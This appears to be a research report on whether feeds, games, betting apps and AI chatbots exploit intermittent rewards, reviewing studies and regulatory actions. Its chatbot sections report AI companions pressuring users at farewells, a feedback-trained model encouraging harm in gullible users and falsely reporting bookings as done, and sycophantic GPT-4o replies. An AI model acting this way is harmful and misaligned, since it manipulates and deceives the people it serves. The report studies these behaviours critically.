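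In an experiment for *SILC* (2026), participants watched two sessions of videos that TikTok had picked for them, one in the original order and one in an order the researchers had altered. They rated each session an average of 4.92 out of 7 for engagement. This is weak evidence about whether the timing of good videos matters, because shuffling an unpredictable sequence leaves it unpredictable, and a rating given afterwards is a poor guide to when someone would have stopped. The choice of videos may matter more than their order, since *Counting How the Seconds Count* found that secretly dropping a few from the sequence quickly made the experience worse.

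In their review *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026) concluded that intermittent reward remains "incompletely tested" in short video. Unpredictability is usually mixed with novelty, differences in quality and the recommender's adaptation, so researchers who find heavy use cannot tell which of them caused it. Another 2026 review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, found no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms use a variable-ratio schedule.

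Some other explanations have experimental support. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, changed the TikTok feed so that users had to start each video themselves. Users felt more in control and lost track of time less. When 88 TikTok users switched for a week to a feed less tailored to their interests, they opened the app less often and for less time, felt more in control and enjoyed it less. Neither change was designed to alter only the odds of a good video, and a less tailored feed probably contains fewer good videos as well as less predictable ones.

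### Refreshing, swiping and waiting for likes

Critics often compare pull-to-refresh, the gesture of dragging a page down to load new posts, to pulling a slot machine's lever, and the comparison fits some feeds better than others. If the software reshuffles old posts at every pull to show something different, pulling more often brings more rewards, as on a slot machine. If new posts appear only when other people write them, the user is on something like a variable-interval schedule, and pulling twice as often brings hardly any more posts. An inspector can check which kind of feed an app uses by refreshing an account repeatedly while its contacts post nothing.

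Dating apps come closer to a ratio schedule, because each extra swipe is another chance of a match. According to *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of Tinder, has acknowledged that behaviourist research on rewards inspired the app's algorithms. That is unusually direct evidence of where the idea came from, but an inspector would still need to find out what odds the app gives different users and whether those odds keep people swiping.

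The evidence on likes is better, though it concerns a slightly different question. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. They treated posting like an animal's lever presses. Each post takes effort and brings likes, so a person who has been getting more likes loses more by waiting. Their model predicts shorter gaps between posts when likes are plentiful. On Instagram, the gaps were shorter by about 18%, or roughly eight hours, when the model's estimate of recent reward was high. On the forums they were 8% to 18% shorter. For about 70% of Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes had no effect.

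To test for cause and effect, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes on a mock social network for 25 minutes. Posts drew between 0 and 9 likes at random in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce. Each half used ten equally likely numbers, so likes were equally unpredictable in both, and the experiment tested the effect of the number of likes, not their unpredictability. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024) also compared high and low numbers of likes. A test of unpredictability would keep the average the same, for example by comparing people who always got ten likes with people who got anything from 0 to 20 with an average of ten. No one seems to have published that experiment.

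Even the effect of average likes on posting is less dependable than it first looked. In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users to see whether people posted more after a day with more likes per post. In the largest of their three datasets, people did. In the second, the link disappeared once the researchers compared each user only with their own average and allowed for the previous day's posting. In the third, people tended to post less after a day with more likes.

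The result for depression was more consistent. In all three datasets, people with a reported diagnosis or stronger symptoms responded more positively to likes than others did. The differences were small, between 0.008 and 0.026 on a standardised scale, and the study doesn't show whether depression makes people more responsive to likes or the reverse. In the second dataset, the difference was significant only when Mirea and colleagues split people into high and low groups, not when they used the full five-point scale. Still, they estimated each person's response to likes from their posting history alone. A platform holds the same records for every user, so it could make the same estimate without asking anyone about their mental health.

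### Notifications

Notifications arrive at irregular times and only some of them matter, so people often describe them as an intermittent reward. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of making them predictable. For two weeks, an app on the phones of 237 people in India delivered notifications as usual, every hour on the hour, three times a day or not at all. Compared with people who got notifications as usual, those who got three batches a day unlocked their phones less (an average of 37 times rather than 57) and reported less stress and better concentration.

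The benefit of three batches may come from fewer interruptions rather than from predictability, because hourly batches were just as regular but changed almost nothing except making people feel less interrupted. The evidence for any effect on phone unlocking is also weak, since a test across all four groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059). None of the schedules changed how much people felt they were overusing their phones, and those who received no notifications became more anxious.

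Companies already use machine learning to choose when to send people messages. *Personalized Execution Time Optimization for Billion-Scale Scheduled Jobs* (2022) describes a system that picks a time for each user. In live experiments, it improved the efficiency of push notifications by about 8% and of text messages by 3%, with no measurable effect on email. For text messages, the best guide was when a person usually spent time in the app, which worked better than when they clicked on notifications. The company would have stopped the rollout if more people had opted out or switched notifications off. That safeguard can detect users who are annoyed, but people who check compulsively have no particular reason to opt out, and their engagement would look like success.

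Here a real product learned when to message each person, but this isn't evidence that it learned to be unpredictable. It probably made messages arrive at more regular times of each person's day.

### Creators and the chance of going viral

People who post videos are less likely to be rewarded than people who watch them. On a network where posts go mainly to followers, a creator builds an audience gradually and can guess how many people will see the next post. In the donated records, a median of only 10% of the videos TikTok recommended came from accounts the viewer followed. The recommender sets most of a creator's reach separately for each video, so a newcomer has some chance of a huge audience, and an established creator can post to almost nobody.

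The feed also makes success look common. Suppose that out of 1,000 videos, one gets a million views and the other 999 get 200 each. The hit is only 0.1% of the videos but gets 83% of the views. A would-be creator who judges the odds from the feed sees mostly hits, because failures reach few people. That person resembles the lucky minority in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment. People who post their own videos learn that hits are rare, unless an early video happens to do well.

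A platform could make that happen. In January 2023, Emily Baker-White reported in *Forbes* that staff at TikTok and its parent company ByteDance could push chosen videos to a target number of views, a practice they called heating. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for around 1% to 2% of daily views. TikTok said it promoted some videos to diversify the feed and introduce celebrities and new creators, and that these made up about 0.002% of videos in US feeds. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of videos.

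Heating shows that people as well as software influence how likely a video is to spread. According to the report, TikTok used it to court influencers and business partners, and some employees had boosted their own accounts or those of people close to them. These uses are marketing and favouritism. To show that a platform exploits creators' misjudgement of chance, an investigator would need to find a more specific pattern, such as extra reach for new creators that stops once they post regularly, or a boost that arrives whenever a creator seems about to give up. Such a pattern would appear in the platform's logs, which record each video's reach and each creator's posting history.

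### Matchmaking that tries to stop players quitting

In an online game, the software that picks a player's opponent influences whether the player wins. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed pairing players so that as few as possible quit. Several of the researchers worked at the games company Electronic Arts, and they used data from 36.9 million one-on-one matches by 1.68 million players of one of its games.

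The chance that a player would stop for at least a week varied with their last three results. It was 5.1% after three losses, 3.7% after three wins, and lowest, at 2.6% to 2.7%, after a few sequences that included two losses followed by a win. Players with different records may differ in other ways, so the sequence did not necessarily cause the quitting. Software that minimises quitting would act on the pattern either way.

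For any two players, the system estimates each one's chance of winning from their skill ratings and looks up how likely each is to quit after a win, a loss or a draw. It then adds the two players' risks of quitting. Suppose one player has lost twice and the opponent has won twice, and ignore draws. If the losing player wins this time, that player has a 2.7% chance of quitting and the opponent 4.9%, a total of 7.6%. If the losing player loses again, the chances are 5.1% and 3.7% respectively, a total of 8.8%. The expected total is 8.0% if the opponent is weaker and the losing player has a 70% chance of winning, but 8.4% if the opponent is stronger and that chance is 30%. The system therefore favours a match that the losing player will probably win. It calculates the expected total for every possible pair in the waiting pool and chooses the set of matches with the lowest combined risk.

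The software gives players a win after losses because the records link that sequence with players staying. Its designers can choose a different target, and Chen and colleagues mention playing time and spending as alternatives.

In a simulation that counted players who continued within eight hours, the system kept only 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill, or about 261 instead of 259 when 500 players were waiting. With 100 waiting, it kept slightly fewer than skill matching. Chen and colleagues calculated that the advantage would grow to 15% over 20 rounds, but this assumes that it compounds at the same rate every round. Their simulation also used the same model to choose the pairings and to determine who quit. Real players would depart from the model's predictions, and some might notice the pattern and resent it.

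Chen and colleagues do not report using the system in a live game, but other publishers have tested how matchmaking rules affect return rates. Activision reported in 2024 that when it gave skill less weight in matchmaking for some *Call of Duty* players, most of them came back less often. In that game, matching players more closely by skill was both fairer and better for business.

Random item drops are a simpler case because the developer sets the odds. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025) gives the example of a rare item that appears after a player has killed an enemy an unpredictable number of times, which is a simple variable-ratio schedule. The paper also cites research in which animals that had worked for unpredictable rewards later made riskier choices than animals on a fixed ratio. That research does not show whether players carry such a habit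 from free item drops to paid loot boxes.

### Multi-leg bets and trading games

A multi-leg bet, which Americans call a parlay, combines several bets and pays only if all of them win. It turns ordinary bets into a longshot and increases both the payout and the bookmaker's margin. At common American odds, a $10 bet on an even contest returns $19.09 if it wins. Its average return is about $9.55, so the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of the stake on average. A $10 parlay of five such bets pays about $254, with a 1 in 32 chance of winning. The average return drops to $7.92, so the bookmaker keeps almost 21%.

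Tversky and Kahneman's median figures suggest why people buy the worse ticket. By their formula, a chance at the single bet's payout is worth as much to the bettor as getting about $7 for sure, and a chance at the five-leg ticket's payout is worth about $19. Counting the stake as a possible loss makes both less attractive but leaves the five-leg ticket ahead. Real operators also keep more of the money staked on multi-leg bets, typically around 15% to 20% compared with about 5% on single bets in US states that publish the split, such as Illinois and New Jersey.

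Bettors can check the price of a combined bet on five separate matches by multiplying the odds, but this doesn't work when all the bets are on one match, because events like a star player scoring and the team winning tend to happen together. The bookmaker uses a model to set the price, and few customers could tell whether it is fair.

An app that arranged its home screen to raise revenue per customer would tend to promote these bets, since customers like them and the operator keeps more of each stake. It could also learn which customers like them most. The public evidence that bookmakers do this is weaker than the evidence on margins. In April 2025, Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest American sports betting apps, alleging that they used customers' data to target people with gambling problems. The allegation concerns vulnerable customers in general rather than those who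 prefer longshots. To show that an app exploits a longshot preference, a regulator would need records of which bets the software offered each customer and what it had predicted about that customer.

Trading apps have borrowed some of the same devices. For years, the American app Robinhood gave new customers a free share picked at random, usually worth only a few dollars. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published an experiment in 2024 in which more than 9,000 people used a simulated trading app. A version with points and a prize draw raised the number of trades by 12%, and one with push notifications raised it by 11%.

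The prize draw worked better than offering no prize, but a guaranteed reward of the same average value might have worked just as well. In a 2022 experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission, people who earned points for trading made 39% more trades than those who didn't, although the points were worth almost nothing. The two experiments used different apps and participants, so their percentages aren't comparable. Still, the results suggest that a rule aimed only at random prizes would miss much of what makes people trade more.

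### The European findings on TikTok and the US trials

The European Commission has come closest to a public ruling on these features. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms in the EU must assess and reduce the risks of their design. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026: on addictive design in February, on the protection of minors in July and on the For You feed in November.

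The February findings covered TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender system. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that constantly "rewarding" users with new content feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". The Commission describes a steady supply of rewards with no stopping point, but does not claim that the rewards are unpredictable.

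The November findings are that someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets shown more of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports officials as saying that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it chooses videos and to give more weight to preferences users state themselves. This would change what the system learns from and could address several bad habits at once, including any that depend on chance.

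TikTok rejects the findings. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the company called the February findings "categorically false". It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". In November the case was still preliminary, with a possible fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. The Commission's argument rests on TikTok's duty to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission could win without proving how the feed schedules its rewards.

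US court filings against Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, quote an employee who worried that chasing more sessions would make the product more addictive, and who compared intermittent rewards to slot machines. The remark shows that someone at the company understood the psychology, but not that engineers designed rewards around it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said their apps had harmed her. The jury considered the products' design as a whole, so its verdict does not settle what part chance played.

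### When uneven rewards count as evidence

Platforms can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that variable quality doesn't prove exploitation, because every feed has it, including one that lists posts in chronological order. Newspapers, libraries and conversations with friends are also uneven, and nobody calls them slot machines. A recommender designed only to find videos each person will like would still show plenty of dull ones, because it can't predict people's tastes perfectly and has to try new things to learn them.

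Rising use doesn't show that users are better off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user with two decision-making systems, one impulsive and one that considers what is worthwhile. In this model, use rises when a platform improves its content, but also when it makes the content more "moreish", so that people continue on impulse while getting less out of it. In the second case the user may eventually quit altogether, but until then the usage figures look much the same in both.

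Stronger evidence would come from when a system shows its best items. Suppose a feed holds ten videos that it scores at 90 out of 100 for a user and ninety that it scores at 40. A feed designed only to please users will play most of the 90s early, while one that has learned to ration them will spread them out and bring one forward when the user seems about to leave. Spacing alone would be ambiguous, because a feed may also space its best videos for variety. But variety would not explain spacing that matches a user's predicted chance of leaving. An investigator with the logs could compare users with similar tastes but different predicted chances of leaving, and see whether the timing of the better videos followed the prediction.

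An experiment could then test whether the unpredictability affects users' behaviour. The platform would show two groups videos of the same average quality, with the better videos arriving in a regular pattern for one group and at random for the other. It would then compare how long people stayed and whether they stayed longer than they had intended. If the random group overstayed more often, unpredictability would partly explain why. If the groups behaved alike, an inspector would do better to look at autoplay, personalisation or the number of videos on offer.

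## Where chatbots and AI companions reward users by chance

A chatbot composes each reply, so the company behind it has more control over the quality and warmth of what the user sees next than a company whose video feed can only choose among videos made by other people. Chance can enter through randomly drawn answers, warmth that varies from one message to the next, game features such as points and prize draws, and hints, just as the user tries to leave, that something interesting is still to come. Only the hints have been tested in large experiments. Claims about the rest rely on theory and users' self-reports.

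### Answers drawn at random

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. If there were only two candidates and one scored a point higher, the software would pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5 and 62% of the time at 2. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same question may get a useful answer once and a poor one the next time.

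Many chatbots have a regenerate button, which produces a new answer to the same message. If each answer has a fixed chance p of satisfying the user, the number of answers needed to get a good one is unpredictable and averages 1/p. This is a variable-ratio reward schedule, like that of a gambling machine. At p = 0.2, users need five answers on average, and about 11% still have no good one after ten.

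*The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (Shen and Yoon, 2025) names four chatbot features that might encourage addictive use: answers that vary between tries, text that appears word by word, notifications, and empathetic, agreeable replies. It compares the varying answers to a slot machine because uncertain rewards tend to increase the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. *Sycophancy and Addiction* (2026), a set of research notes that covers the paper, points out that Shen and Yoon inferred this effect from neuroscience and did not measure it in chatbot users.

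The comparison with slot machines is imperfect because chatbot users can often improve their odds by rewording a request or adding detail. But the randomness of the answers makes it hard to tell which changes helped. Someone who rewords a request after three bad answers and then gets a good one may credit the new wording, even if the old wording would have worked as well on a fourth try. This could produce an illusion of control, though nobody seems to have tested for one in chatbot users.

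Randomness also makes it hard to know when to give up. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a tool can do a task, and that if it can, each try has a one-in-five chance of success. After five failures, there is still about a 25% chance that the tool can do the task, and after ten, about 10%. Continuing for a while is sensible if each try takes little time or money and the result is valuable. It becomes expensive if the tool charges for every attempt, as some image generators do.

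How the company charges determines whether it gains from these repeated attempts. If it sells each image separately and the chance of a good one falls from 40% to 20%, a customer who keeps going until satisfied will buy five images on average instead of two and a half. With a flat subscription, the extra attempts use computing power and bring in no extra revenue. An investigator could therefore use the price list to see whether the company gains from repeated attempts before examining any software.

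Critics have said much the same of AI coding tools, on which a programmer can always try one more prompt. This is opinion, and no published experiment seems to have tested it by varying how predictably a coding or image tool succeeds. The nearest evidence is about how well programmers judge how much the tools help them. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much stronger, so the slowdown itself is out of date. The developers may have remembered the tools' successes better than their failures, but the trial did not test that explanation.

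### Warmth that varies from turn to turn

A companion chatbot is an AI product that maintains a personal relationship with its user through conversation over time. Its rewards are partly emotional, such as a compliment, a confession or a sense of being understood. These rewards come and go because the chatbot's replies are randomly sampled, and sometimes because a safety filter cuts off a romantic scene or an update changes the character's manner. People often say that a human partner who alternates between affection and coldness is hard to leave, and critics fear that a chatbot could be hard to leave for the same reason.

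Some users report sudden changes in a chatbot's behaviour. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and the researchers' own test conversations on Character.AI. One interviewee said that her companion would break off from cheerful chat to plead with her not to abandon it. Sometimes she comforted it, and sometimes she pressed regenerate and then felt bad about erasing what it had said. In another case, a woman asked the chatbot Claude for an essay, and it added an acknowledgements section thanking its "human romantic partner". She took this unexpected line as a confession of love, and a relationship followed, which steady compliments might not have led to.

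Other users told Hiniker and colleagues that their companions picked fights, for instance by accusing the users of not really loving them. One user pointed out that arguments quickly used up the free messages, after which the user had to pay. A quarrel followed by a reconciliation looks much like an intermittent reward, and here it also brought in money. But these are individual stories in a position paper. Hiniker and colleagues do not report how often the quarrels happened, whether the affection followed any schedule, or whether people with less predictable companions used them more.

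The best experiment on warmth kept each person's chatbot about equally warm throughout. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model's internal activity so that it behaved, to varying degrees, like someone seeking a relationship. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

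In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. But people grew more attached. Each week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and these ratings rose over the month, faster for those with a warm version. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the AI understood them declined over the month, and the four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health.

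Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to continue it, and gambling is a standard example of wanting that outlasts liking. Something similar developed in this trial without deliberate alternation between warm and cold, so steady warmth may be enough to produce it. Kirk and colleagues also found that moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so a company seeking attachment would have reason to limit a chatbot's affection even if predictability made no difference. They varied the amount of warmth but not its timing, so a chatbot that alternated between warm and cold might have produced more attachment or less.

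### Points, streaks and random items

Some companion apps use rewards like those in video games. Replika awards experience points for chatting, and Ani, an animated companion that xAI launched in 2025, had an affection score that users could raise to unlock more intimate content. A score with a published threshold works like a fixed-ratio schedule, because users can see how far away the next reward is. If the software scores each message by rules users can't see, progress becomes less predictable and the schedule becomes closer to variable-ratio.

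The companion app Talkie has offered random draws of collectible cards showing its characters. These draws work like loot boxes if users can pay for them. Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, are less like gambling because they involve little chance. Users know that missing a day will end the streak, and the prospect of losing it pressures them to keep using the app.

An inspector can check the odds of a card draw more easily than the odds of an affectionate reply, because the developer writes the card odds into the program. The odds of an affectionate reply depend on the model's training, the conversation so far and the random draw of each token. It is less clear how card draws affect users. People who feel attached to a character may value a picture of it more than an ordinary game item, but no experiment seems to have compared random with guaranteed rewards in a companion app.

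### Hints of something withheld at the goodbye

Users of companion apps often say goodbye before they leave, so the software can detect when they are about to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of recorded conversations with three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones.

De Freitas and colleagues then examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and classified them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation,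 produced none, so the behaviour is avoidable.

Most of this pressure was guilt, neediness or insistence. Replies that promised some benefit for staying, such as a selfie the character had just taken, made up 15.5% of the manipulative ones and followed about 6% of all farewells on the five apps. These replies are the ones relevant to chance, because the user doesn't know whether the benefit will be worth staying for.

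To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random, and people could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
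|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint had by far the largest effect, a difference in messages of 1.31 standard deviations, which is very large for a single sentence. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment unchanged.

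The design probably exaggerates how much longer the hint would keep someone in a real app. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, and many may have had no pressing reason to go. The neutral reply also gave them nothing to answer, while "one more thing" invited them to ask what it was. People who received the hint wrote only about five words per message. A harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, would have been a better comparison because it would have separated the effect of withholding something from the effect of continuing to talk.

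The experiment also did not test a reward schedule, because each person received only one reply to one farewell. De Freitas and colleagues describe the tactics as working "not through classic nudges or reward loops". On a real app, whatever the chatbot adds after a farewell might be worth hearing only sometimes, and a user might learn to wait for it. That would be an intermittent reward for staying, but nobody has followed users for long enough to see whether this happens.

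As the last column of the table shows, people who saw the neediest and most coercive endings were much more likely to say they would abandon the app, whereas the hint made no measurable difference. Software scored only on messages might learn any of the five tactics. If it also lost points when users left for good, training would favour keeping the hint and dropping the tactics that people notice and resent.

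### What training on approval or engagement could teach

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training on engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Companies train these models on text full of human farewells and guilt, so a model might produce such replies without any pressure to keep users.

Training a chatbot to increase session length or return visits could in principle also make its warmth intermittent, while training it on users' approval of each reply pushes it towards constant warmth. Suppose users approve of 60% of warm replies and 20% of cool ones. Training that scores each reply on approval would then always favour warm ones. Now suppose users send 20 messages per session when every reply is warm, and 24 when a third of the replies are cool. Only training that scores the whole session could favour the mixture, because the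 benefit of a cool reply appears in later messages.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a chatbot targeted its approval at particular users but did not ration it. A small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs.

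When every user rewarded encouragement, the model soon learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The background text described the 2% as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged harm when talking to the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It did this even when the text did not describe the 2% as gullible, as long as it could tell the two groups apart in some other way.

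Safeguards worked poorly. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety training to the user ratings barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it supplied up to 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. In a booking task, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. A rule aimed at one visible tactic could similarly lead a commercial product to switch to another.

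All the users in these experiments were simulated, and another language model supplied their ratings. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten, but training was too unstable to increase the harm. The model learned which users to exploit and did the same thing to them each time. The study did not show it learning when to withhold a reward, though more capable training methods might produce that behaviour.

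About half a year later, OpenAI reported a similar pressure in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Its tests on live users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The updated model gave users too much approval, and gave it too reliably, as one would expect when training scores each reply separately.

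Training on engagement has been public since at least 2023, when Irvine and colleagues described a system on the companion app Chai in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a model to score replies by how likely the user was to carry on talking. The chatbot drafted several replies and sent the highest-scoring one. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

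That method would tend to make rewards more regular. If each draft has a 20% chance of being engaging and the scoring model always picks the best one, choosing among four drafts gives an engaging reply 59% of the time. The company is in effect regenerating replies for the user. Of the five companion apps that used manipulative farewells, Chai also used them least often, though De Freitas and colleagues tested it two years later, when the system may have changed. Engagement training can keep people talking, but in this case it may have done so by supplying good replies more consistently.

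OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent but does pay attention to whether people return each day, week or month. Return visits are still a form of engagement, and a model selected for them could in principle learn to leave something unfinished so that users come back.

Legislators in some US states have proposed banning unpredictable rewards in companion chatbots, but no published study seems to show that a deployed chatbot has learned to give affection or good answers on an intermittent schedule. Existing tests would probably miss such a schedule. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a benchmark called DarkBench found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of companion-like behaviour, counts replies that try to keep the user engaged. Both tests can show that a model produces manipulative or engagement-seeking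 replies, but detecting a schedule requires data on the timing of many replies to the same person and on what that person did next.

### Other reasons people use chatbots heavily

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 posts and comments, from 14 Reddit forums, in which people described their own use as addictive. It concluded that people become dependent because a chatbot gives them exactly what they want with hardly any effort, so the main attraction it describes is close to the opposite of an unpredictable reward.

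They identified three types. In the most common, with 125 cases, people became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In 86 cases people became emotionally attached to a chatbot as though it were a friend or partner, and in 13 they compulsively asked it questions. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with work or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down.

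People in the first group often mentioned being able to customise their stories, and those in the second mentioned loneliness and constant validation. Shen and colleagues looked for features that earlier research had suggested, including those on Shen and Yoon's list. They found support for agreeable replies and instant answers as causes, but did not report the randomness of answers as a separate one. One person said that the variety of new responses made AI search more addictive than ordinary browsing. That could mean unpredictability or just novelty, and people may not recognise how a reward schedule affects their behaviour.

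The posts can't show how common the problem is, because Shen and colleagues searched for people who already thought they had it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* also notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and some psychologists doubt that the evidence of harm justifies calling it addiction. The posts are more useful for understanding what people got from the chatbot. Nearly all of those who tried to replace roleplay with hobbies or other creative outlets, such as writing stories, said it helped. Making real connections helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the view in *The adaptive ecological trap* that heavy use may make up for something missing elsewhere in a person's life.

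Usefulness is a simpler explanation for frequent chatbot use than chance rewards. Someone who consults a chatbot forty times a day may have that many questions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and this did not change as the novelty of the warm versions wore off.

Users' distress when a chatbot changes is also poor evidence of intermittent reward, because people grieve when they lose something reliably good too. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal.

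Making a chatbot's warmth less predictable while keeping the average the same could help distinguish between the two explanations. Use should fall if constant approval keeps people talking, but if intermittent approval does, use should rise or at least last longer after the warmth is withdrawn. Hochman and Erev's experiments suggest that both explanations could be partly right, since reliable rewards produced more responding while they lasted and intermittent ones produced more persistence afterwards. On present evidence, constant approval explains more of what chatbot users describe.

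### Gambling advice from chatbots

A chatbot can also distort how people judge the odds of games run by others. In September 2025, Jon Reed of the technology site CNET reported asking ChatGPT and Gemini for college football tips. Both suggested a bet even though he had just asked for help with problem gambling in the same conversation. When he opened a new conversation by mentioning problem gambling and then asked for tips, they declined. His test covered only a handful of conversations, so it can't show how often this happens. It does suggest that repeated betting questions earlier in a conversation can outweigh a mention of problem gambling that would otherwise lead the chatbot to decline, and a regular gambler's conversation is likely to contain such questions.

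Language models may also gamble badly. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had models play a simulated slot machine, with either fixed bets or bets they could choose, and looked for signs of addiction such as chasing losses. This is relevant to software that places bets for its user, but it doesn't show what a chatbot would tell a person who asked for advice.

Even a modest error in a stated probability can make a longshot bet look profitable. At the American odds used earlier, a bettor has to win 52.4% of single bets to break even. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a hopeful user and gives a 60% chance of winning each of five contests that are really 50-50. A single $10 bet then appears to return $11.45 on average but actually returns $9.55. If the user combines all five into one $10 bet, the errors multiply, and the bet appears to return almost $20 on average but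 actually returns $7.92.

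## How to test whether a product exploits misjudged chance

A product exploits misjudged chance if uncertain rewards lead people to use it or spend on it more than equally good predictable rewards would, and those people would rather have stopped. Uneven rewards alone are weak evidence of this. An inspector can test for it in six steps.

### Step 1: Name the reward and the action it follows

In a feed, the action might be a swipe and the reward a video the viewer enjoys. In a companion app, the action might be sending a message and the reward an affectionate reply. The inspector should write down which action and reward to test before collecting data, because a product offers many possible rewards and some will look suspicious by luck. Someone who runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of getting at least one false alarm.

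The definition of a good video should not rely on continued use. If a good video is one that people watch to the end, good videos will correlate with longer use whatever their timing. Asking a sample of users to rate videos avoids this problem.

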